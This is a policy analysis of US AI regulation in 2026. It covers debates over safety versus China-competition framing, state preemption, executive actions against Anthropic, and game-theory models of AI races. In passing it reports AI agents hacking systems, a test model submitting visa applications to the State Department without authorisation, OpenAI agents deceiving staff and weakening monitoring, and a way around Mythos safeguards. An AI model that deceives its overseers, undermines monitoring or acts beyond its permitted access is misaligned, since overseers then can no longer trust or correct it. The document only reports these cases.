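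Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that California has "debunked" the warning that rules will make America lose its lead, because many of the world's top AI companies are still there after eleven months under SB 53. Their staying does count against the more extreme warnings. But that is a short time, and a law may slow a company's work without making it leave. SB 53 also requires much less than a rule that would let officials block a release, so we can't tell from its record how such a rule would affect America's lead.

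### The China argument against state laws

Opponents of AI rules have cited competition with China most persistently in the debate over preemption. They argue that a developer facing 50 different sets of rules will fall behind a rival that faces one. Supporters of a single strong federal standard can make the same argument, but the first attempts at preemption would have removed state rules without replacing them.

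In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget measure. Cruz led the effort in the Senate and argued that state regulation would hold back the market. Attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators objected, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

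The budget bill needed only a simple majority, not 60 votes. The ban's supporters also had a Republican Senate, a sympathetic president and a familiar argument about China, but they still lost. But senators opposed preemption less strongly than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail, and several Republicans who disliked this version were open to another.

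The next attempt came in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. Trump supported him on social media, writing that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology replied that the proposal had nothing to do with defence, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called it "a poison pill". Congress left the ban out. A link to China can help get a measure into the defence bill, as it did with chip controls, but only if the bill's negotiators find the link convincing.

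Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The draft that Quinlan describes also limited funding for states with "onerous" laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the department has to persuade courts to strike it down. California's law took effect in January 2026 as planned, and Illinois passed its own law later that year.

Opponents of new federal rules made the argument again in the summer of 2026. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Republican congressman Babin (2026) wrote that the race depended on "smart policy, not government control". In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would cost America its "edge to China". None of the bills in the table would stop AI development as a whole, although the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would let officials stop a particular model. Johnson's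 warning is more persuasive against a general halt than against safety plans or audits.

The competition frame has a mixed record even for the side that uses it most. It did not remove the state laws. Federal rules failed to pass while opponents were warning about China, but most bills fail anyway, so this is weak evidence that the warnings worked.

#### The conservative reply

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also wants the United States to beat China, but it raised public trust as a concern in the debate over preempting state AI laws. In December 2025 it cited surveys in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. It argued that the US government has to persuade people to adopt AI because it can't order them to, as China's can. Heritage therefore wanted Congress to pass federal standards before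 overriding conflicting state laws.

The argument gives Republicans a way to support AI rules without giving up the race with China. Its weak point is the claim that rules would lead people to use AI more. Heritage reports that three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI if there were safeguards such as regulation, but their survey answers may not predict what they would do. Distrust may be slowing adoption, but adoption has still grown without federal rules, from the tenth of businesses that Heritage cited to a quarter in Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

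Heritage's argument also fits some rules better than others. Customers might well trust a chatbot more if the law protected children from it, and the article's example is chatbots that encourage self-harm. A rule requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents to the Commerce Department seems less likely to persuade an office manager to buy more AI software.

#### The security case for a federal law

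Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, also prefer federal action. They want Congress, not the states, to act decisively to control AI because it is central to national security and foreign relations.

The argument for federal control makes the most sense for tasks that only the federal government can do well, such as classified testing or negotiating shared rules with Beijing. But a state can require a company to publish a safety plan, and three do. If states stop acting because of this argument and Congress still passes no law, developers could be left with no binding rules.

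The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by combining federal duties with preemption. Its first version was part of a broader discussion draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The more specific July bill would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect minors and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

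Many safety advocates don't want to make this trade. In September 2026, 20 organizations signed a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), asking for mandatory federal standards and independent audits that would leave states free to go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They mentioned national security in passing, did not mention China, and wrote plainly of "plausibly existential risks to humanity". After the summer's incidents, they may have decided they no longer needed to appeal to national security or competition with China.

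### Party, president, money and events

The table can't show whether a safety frame works better than a security frame. The rules that passed are mostly labelled "safety", but they passed in states governed by Democrats, while the federal bills had to get through a Republican Congress. The Illinois bill would probably have failed in the U.S. Senate under any name. Comparing the federal bills with each other can't show which frame was better at getting a bill passed either, because none of them became law.

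President Trump's opposition to restrictions on American AI companies made every federal AI bill harder to pass, because Republican leaders had little reason to spend time on a bill he might veto. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told Roll Call in September that he didn't see a solution that was ready for a vote. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day, even though the industry had recently issued its own warnings. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who disagreed that the danger was a "hoax", still wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself.

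The effect of industry money is harder to separate from the effect of framing, because companies pay people to spread the frames that suit them. Technology companies failed to win preemption when it came up again in late 2025, although Walter said they were spending even more on lobbying. Money may be more effective at stopping a bill than at passing one, since opponents only need to succeed at one stage, such as a committee or the Senate floor. That would help explain why the industry lost on preemption but still faced no federal rules.

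The incidents of 2026 changed what lawmakers knew as well as how they talked. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident. By August, Lieu said that further hacks by rogue agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year. If support grew over the summer, a senator might have been responding to the hacks rather than to anyone's framing.

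The two effects are hard to separate in the case of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft on June 4, before the OpenAI incident, so the incident can't be why they began work on it. But the incident gave Houchin a vivid example when the bill appeared in July. It also made a warning about loss of control sound less speculative, which would help a safety frame relative to a warning about China.

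A fairer comparison would need two similar bills, introduced at about the same time in the same Congress, that were framed differently and both reached a vote. The American AI Security Act and the AI Safety Board bill were introduced close together, and neither has passed. But they impose different duties, and the Senate has not held a full vote on both.

### What the Democratic majorities may change

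Democrats will have larger majorities in January 2027 than early reports suggested. By December 1, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If all 56 Democratic senators support an AI bill, it will need four Republican votes to reach 60, instead of the nine needed with a 51-seat majority.

That makes the existing bipartisan bills look more feasible, but Trump can still veto them. To override him, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and, with every member voting, 290 in the House. Democrats would therefore have to win over at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, without losing anyone from their own party. The table gives the number of Republicans needed in the Senate:

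| Democrats supporting the bill | Republicans needed to reach 60 | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 | 11 |
| 53 | 7 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 17 |

A security frame could help win over those last few Republicans, and it might matter more for the president, whose signature would make an override unnecessary. It would have to avoid driving away Democrats who dislike secrecy or want stronger consumer protections. Democrats could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find awkward to veto. But negotiators might drop a rule whose link to defence looks contrived, as they did with the ban on state laws.

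Trahan wants to use the new majorities to pass a stronger FRONTIER Act. The bill would give independent evaluators access inside the largest developers, require companies to report near misses as well as incidents, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. She has also added the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. She now calls provisions that seemed ambitious under a Republican Congress "table stakes". She argues for the bill mainly on the grounds of catastrophic risk, accountability and jobs. She also cites protection from attacks by "bad actors", but she mentions China mainly to reject the claim that rules would surrender America's lead.

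The libertarian Cato Institute reaches the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to limit the new Congress to lighter rules that address the main concerns. If so, the elections could improve the chances of a transparency law more than those of a law giving the government power to block releases. The difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 makes this plausible, although another serious incident could lead Republicans, or Trump himself, to accept stricter rules.

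Committee leadership may matter as much as the number of seats. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, a position that let Cruz decide whether AI bills came up for a vote. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. If they succeed, sponsors will still have to choose among existing committees, and how they frame a bill will still affect which committee has the best claim to it.

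The states may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. Trahan says Massachusetts lawmakers are asking how far they can go on AI rules, and New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. More state laws would give developers more reason to accept a federal standard that replaces them, but would also give Democrats in Congress more to lose by agreeing to preemption.

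## Executive action taken on national-security grounds

While Congress debated bills for AI developers, the Trump administration acted on its own, citing national security. Of its six main actions between March and October 2026, only two had legal force against a developer, and both targeted Anthropic. The other four depended on companies' cooperation.

| Action | Legal basis | What developers must do | Who sees the results | How it can end |
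|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic, March | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Anthropic loses Pentagon contracts | The Pentagon, and courts after a lawsuit | The Pentagon or a court lifts it |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | The president's general authority | Nothing, but it invites them to share models before release | Security agencies and the developer | Any president revokes it |
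| Commerce letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Export control law | Get a licence before any foreigner uses two models | Commerce and Anthropic | Commerce sends another letter, as it did after 18 days |
| White House accord, September 29 | None | Keep a promise to set up controls and audits | Auditors and a committee of the company's board | A company stops complying |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | The president's decision | Report incidents, though no new rule says so | The president and his chief of staff | The president disbands it |
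| Ten practices for testing AI agents, October 16 | None (agency advice) | Nothing | Anyone can read the advice, but no one has to report following it | The agencies withdraw it |

### An order on testing that requires no tests

The executive order followed the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed intelligence officials. According to the news site NOTUS, the administration's tone on AI safety changed with that release. An early version of the order would have given the government 90 days with a new model, but Trump cancelled the signing in May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

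The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico calling this a victory for the industry's campaign against heavier oversight, so the race with China may not have been the only reason for the cut. Still, the competition frame had worked against the security frame inside the White House before any opponent in Congress could use it.

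The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out this process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, develops a classified test of how well models can hack. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
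3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

The order cites no specific statute as its basis. It states that nothing in this process authorizes mandatory licensing, and it gives no one a right to enforce it in court. Its firm instructions are to the government. For example, the Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian agencies' computers.

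The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That is true of the White House but less so of the government as a whole, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI for security testing, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Biden's 2023 order had included mandatory information-sharing, NOTUS reported. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order, but voluntary testing continued under his administration.

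By August the administration had reportedly completed the testing framework. It briefed the leading companies but did not publish the document and reportedly never will, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, regardless of how capable they are or whether a Chinese company made them. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

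### Export controls on an American model

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The Commerce Department did this through an "is-informed letter", a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered access to Mythos and Fable by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone that Friday night.

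According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, the Commerce Department acted because another American company warned that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method could let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. A model that can do this is close to the standard example of a dangerous model in arguments that treat AI as a national-security issue. No statute let the government block a release on those grounds, so Commerce used two provisions written for exports. One permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

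Mayer Brown found both uses new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. It had also told companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export, and three of its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January partly because Commerce seemed to lack the power to control such use. A risk from Chinese or Russian spies also doesn't obviously justify a licence requirement for a user in Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

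Members of Congress also objected. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the action a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the wider AI industry. A month later, the head of Commerce's export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

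Commerce eased the restriction in stages. On June 26 it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and extended access to the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the partners as major American firms and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department's letter also recorded a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details of that work. The restriction had also harmed security, because allies abroad lost a tool they used for cyber defence.

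The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the beginnings of a system in which the government controls the release of frontier models. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, as a short-term step towards wider availability. No law required it to agree, but Commerce had just shown what it could do to a competitor, and a company in OpenAI's position might reasonably have treated the request as more than a suggestion.

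On June 30 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The requirement was the only binding part of what may have been a new system. Anthropic said in a post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that it would start restoring access the next day. Because the controls ended so quickly, the courts may never fully test Commerce's reading of the law.

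### The Pentagon's blacklist

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree. When it did not, he announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology (Venable, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026).

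The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. It acted under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits. One determination was dated March 3, but the company did not receive it until March 19, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed with the federal appeals court in Washington.

The courts disagreed at first. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the other, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case went on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Together, the rulings meant that Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but could keep working with other agencies, according to MeriTalk.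 Defence contractors could still use Claude, but not for Pentagon work.

On August 27 Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to retaliate against critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

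Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He may have been relying on the second designation, which was still before the appeals court when Lin ruled.

The military has a reasonable case for choosing suppliers that will support every lawful mission, and it could have acted on that by declining to renew a contract. Instead, it responded to a disagreement over terms by using a power meant for saboteurs, which threatened Anthropic's business with other customers. The restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop limited how people could use a powerful AI system, so in this case the administration invoked national security against a developer's own safeguards. The designation came three months before the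 executive order, and advocates who recommended the security frame that summer could already see how officials might use it.

### Promises from the companies

After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer, the White House asked companies to police themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord of September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing": internal controls, a team to oversee them, independent outside auditors, and an independent board committee to review the findings.

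Although Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax two weeks earlier, the accord includes two promises that fit the safety frame, and neither depends on a foreign enemy. The companies promised to work to stop their models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The auditors would check whether the models behave as their designers intended.

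Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to racing between developers would reduce the risks.

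The value of the audits depends on who does them. A company that can choose any auditor may choose a lenient one, and a careful auditor who costs more will lose business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules on auditors partly for this reason (its author works in auditing and would gain from higher standards). California had already begun to address this. Three weeks before the accord, Governor Newsom signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, Lau and colleagues report.

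#### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Its other leaders are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave the force the task of both keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests, so its mandate combines the competition and security frames.

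The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the president's science advisers will write a study of three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The third brings loss of control into an official security review, which AI safety advocates had wanted for years.

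Michael is also to build a system through which companies warn the government about hacks and other incidents. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications to the State Department. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, and they did not announce a penalty. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, is clearer than the Force's warning about what companies must report and when.

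The strongest legal demands on developers that month came from consumer protection law. The FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the accord, a subpoena is compulsory, but it can still be used selectively. Anthropic had warned investors to expect "disproportionate government scrutiny", and Axios wrote that the FTC's focus on the company seemed to confirm this.

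#### Ten practices for testing AI agents

On October 16 the NSA's AI security centre, the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the testing centre formerly called CAISI published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The practices include limiting the tools and networks an agent can reach and keeping monitoring systems where the agent can't tamper with them. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that agents working on its internal code had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

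These ten practices are the best answer to the worry that security agencies would care only about foreign attackers, because they address AI agents that cause harm without any enemy's help. They apply to every developer, and the public can read them. Lawmakers could later make some of them compulsory, but no federal rule currently requires developers to follow any of them.

### Speed and expertise

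The case for executive action is strongest when a danger appears suddenly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the testing order followed in June. The Commerce letter took effect within hours. Congress had had bills on the same subject since 2024 but passed none of them. Few outside organizations could match the NSA's knowledge of hacking, so a test it designs may find dangers that a company's own staff or a consumer agency would miss. Testing can also help the developer learn that a model is dangerous before criminals do.

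Another achievement is that testing survived the change of president. It may have survived because CAISI asked little of developers and gave them expert help in return. If so, the voluntary approach made the programme durable but left CAISI without the power to stop a release.

These actions were narrow at first. The June order defines a covered model only by its ability to hack, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall outside it. The Force's study and the October practices cover more, including biology and control of the models themselves. None of the six actions deals with bias, unfair dismissal or lost jobs. The day after the accord, Newsom signed a California law that stops employers from leaving discipline and firing decisions to AI alone. Advocates of such rules gain little from persuading Washington that AI is a security threat, and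 may lose officials' attention.

### Testing in the open

Representative Lori Trahan argues that AI oversight should happen openly in a civilian department, not inside the national security agencies. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that her draft bill with Jay Obernolte appeared in the same week as the executive order, so lawmakers could compare the two approaches directly. If the government publishes what it asks of developers, voters can judge whether it asks enough, and small developers can prepare without private briefings. Outside researchers can point out tests that miss something important, and courts can tell whether officials treated similar companies alike.

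Supporters of classified testing can reply that some of this work has to stay secret. Publishing the tasks in a hacking test could show criminals which attacks work, and publishing a biological test could help someone choose a pathogen. Developers could also train their models to do well on published questions without making the models any safer. A report on a newly found flaw in a power company's software is dangerous until the company fixes the flaw.

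The reply justifies secrecy about test questions and detailed results, but not about the August framework, which covers who submits a model, when, and what happens next. The government could publish that document without revealing any method of attack. It could also publish how many models it has tested, which developers took part, and whether any of them released a model against its advice. Outsiders currently can't tell whether a 30-day examination is careful or a formality. In August, after the Fable and Mythos restrictions, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for more clarity, citing "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect."

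Trahan's choice of the Commerce Department does not solve the problem by itself, however. Commerce sent the letter to Anthropic without published standards or a review by other agencies. The protection in her bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from its procedure, which would put a time limit on any order to suspend a model and let the developer go to court.

### Rules or favours

A rule sets requirements for everyone it covers and stays in force until someone changes it through a known procedure. By that standard, none of the six actions is a rule for AI developers. The executive order, the accord, the Force and the October practices let companies decide whether to comply. The Commerce letter and the Pentagon designation were compulsory, but each applied to a single company and relied on powers Congress had written for other purposes.

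Most of the arrangement is an exchange of favours. Companies give the government early access to their models, and the government gives them expert advice, a say in who receives a model first, and an assurance that it won't require licences. The Commerce Department restored part of Anthropic's access in the same letter that recorded the company's promise to cooperate on future releases. Such exchanges can make the public safer, but they also reward companies for staying on good terms with officials. A developer that has angered the president can't be sure that its next model will get the same treatment as a rival's.

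Mayer Brown points out that Commerce could identify the technical abilities that worry it and publish a control covering every model that has them. That would make its intervention more like a rule, since developers would know the threshold before releasing a model and a court could check whether Commerce had applied it evenly. Instead, Commerce withdrew the restriction, and the next developer with a model like Mythos has no published standard to consult.

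After the June letter, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In October it circulated a draft bill under which Commerce would have to go to federal court to block a model. According to Lau and colleagues, the government would need to show that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, on a scale close to the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The cause would have to be a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped control.

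Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds. The executive branch has twice used its discretion against Anthropic, so the company has good reason to want a judge involved, but it also has a commercial interest in making the government's task difficult.

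Executive action was easy to adopt and, so far, easy to undo. The Commerce letter was almost certain to be adopted but had almost no chance of lasting. The testing order may last longer because companies find it tolerable, but the next president could revoke it with a signature, while repealing California's SB 53 would take a vote of the legislature.

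## Models of an AI race

President Trump cancelled the first version of his testing order because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help judge when that reasoning makes sense and when it leaves both countries worse off. It can also explain how talk of a race might make the race more dangerous.

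### Careful or fast

Suppose two countries are each trying to build a very powerful AI system. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, to be careful or fast. The example uses made-up numbers:

- A country that wins safely gets 1.
- If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e measures how bad it thinks the rival's victory would be. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.
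- A disaster gives both countries 0.
- If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80 percent of the time.
- A careful winner never causes a disaster, and a fast winner causes one 20 percent of the time.

To find a country's expected payoff, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

- Both careful: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − e) = 1 − 0.5e.
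- Fast against a careful rival: it wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the rival wins with probability 0.2. That gives 0.64 + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.84 − 0.2e.
- Careful against a fast rival: 0.2 + 0.64(1 − e) = 0.84 − 0.64e.
- Both fast: each wins safely with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which gives 0.4 + 0.4(1 − e) = 0.8 − 0.4e.

| Country's choice | Rival's choice | Chance of disaster | Payoff at e = 0.1 | At e = 0.4 | At e = 0.6 |
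|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fast | Careful | 16% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Careful | Fast | 16% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Against a careful rival, care pays better when 1 − 0.5e is greater than 0.84 − 0.2e, which means e is below about 0.53. Against a fast rival, care pays better when 0.84 − 0.64e is greater than 0.8 − 0.4e, which means e is below about 0.17. So there are three possibilities:

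- Below 0.17, a country should be careful whatever its rival does.
- Between 0.17 and 0.53, it should copy its rival. Both countries being careful is stable, because neither gains by changing its choice alone, but so is both being fast. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.
- Above 0.53, it should be fast whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: at e = 0.6 both countries end up with 0.56, though they could have had 0.70 by both being careful.

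In a trust dilemma, a country should be careful when the probability p that its rival will be careful is greater than (0.24e − 0.04) / (0.12 − 0.06e). This threshold is 31 percent at e = 0.3 and 89 percent at e = 0.5.

### How talk could start a race

If leaders believe rhetoric that makes a rival's victory seem worse, e rises. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as Transformer reported. A leader who thought a Chinese victory would be worse than an AI disaster would have an e above 1.

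One country can start the race on its own. Suppose the United States and China both have an e of 0.4 and trust each other to be careful. Speeches in Washington then raise the American e to 0.6, so the United States goes fast. China's e is still 0.4, but its best reply to a fast rival is to go fast as well.

Talk of winning could also have this effect without changing e. A Chinese official who hears that America will do whatever it takes to win may conclude that America has chosen speed. At e = 0.4, China needs to be at least 58 percent confident that America will be careful, so a moderate loss of trust could be enough. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, such as an incentive to cut corners.

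The safety frame, which warns of disaster, might offset some of the effect of the competition frame. If leaders come to value a disaster at −1 instead of 0, both thresholds double, to 0.33 and 1.07. Even two countries with an e of 1 could then both stay careful.

The example can also be used to test the claim that AI rules would let China win. Suppose America's e is 0.6, and a law makes every American developer be careful in a way China can verify. If China's e is 0.4, it will be careful too, and America gets 0.70, compared with 0.56 in an unrestrained race. If China's e is above 0.53, China goes fast and America gets only 0.46. So in this example, the law's opponents are right only if China is hostile enough. The law would also have to be hard to repeal, because America could get 0.72 by switching to speed while China stayed careful.

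### Enmity, information and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

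Armstrong and colleagues use the same payoffs as the example above and call e enmity. They work out the safety level each team chooses when no team could do better by changing its own level alone. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling either enmity (e) or the number of teams (n) halves that level.

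The next table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capabilities | If each knows only its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in every column. Information also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak takes chances to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The risk in this model is always lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', but at low enmity it can be safer for teams to know everyone's strength than only their own.

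Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

### Newer models

Later models differ in their payoffs and therefore in the kind of game they describe. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. They are more likely to speed up when they think the benefit of being first exceeds the risks. When they think the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*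 (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The "winner's advantage" corresponds to e and ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

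For two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- A state will match its rival's pause if it thinks losing control would cost at least 1.6 times as much as a safe win is worth.
- It will pause even while its rival races if the cost is at least 8.9 times as much.

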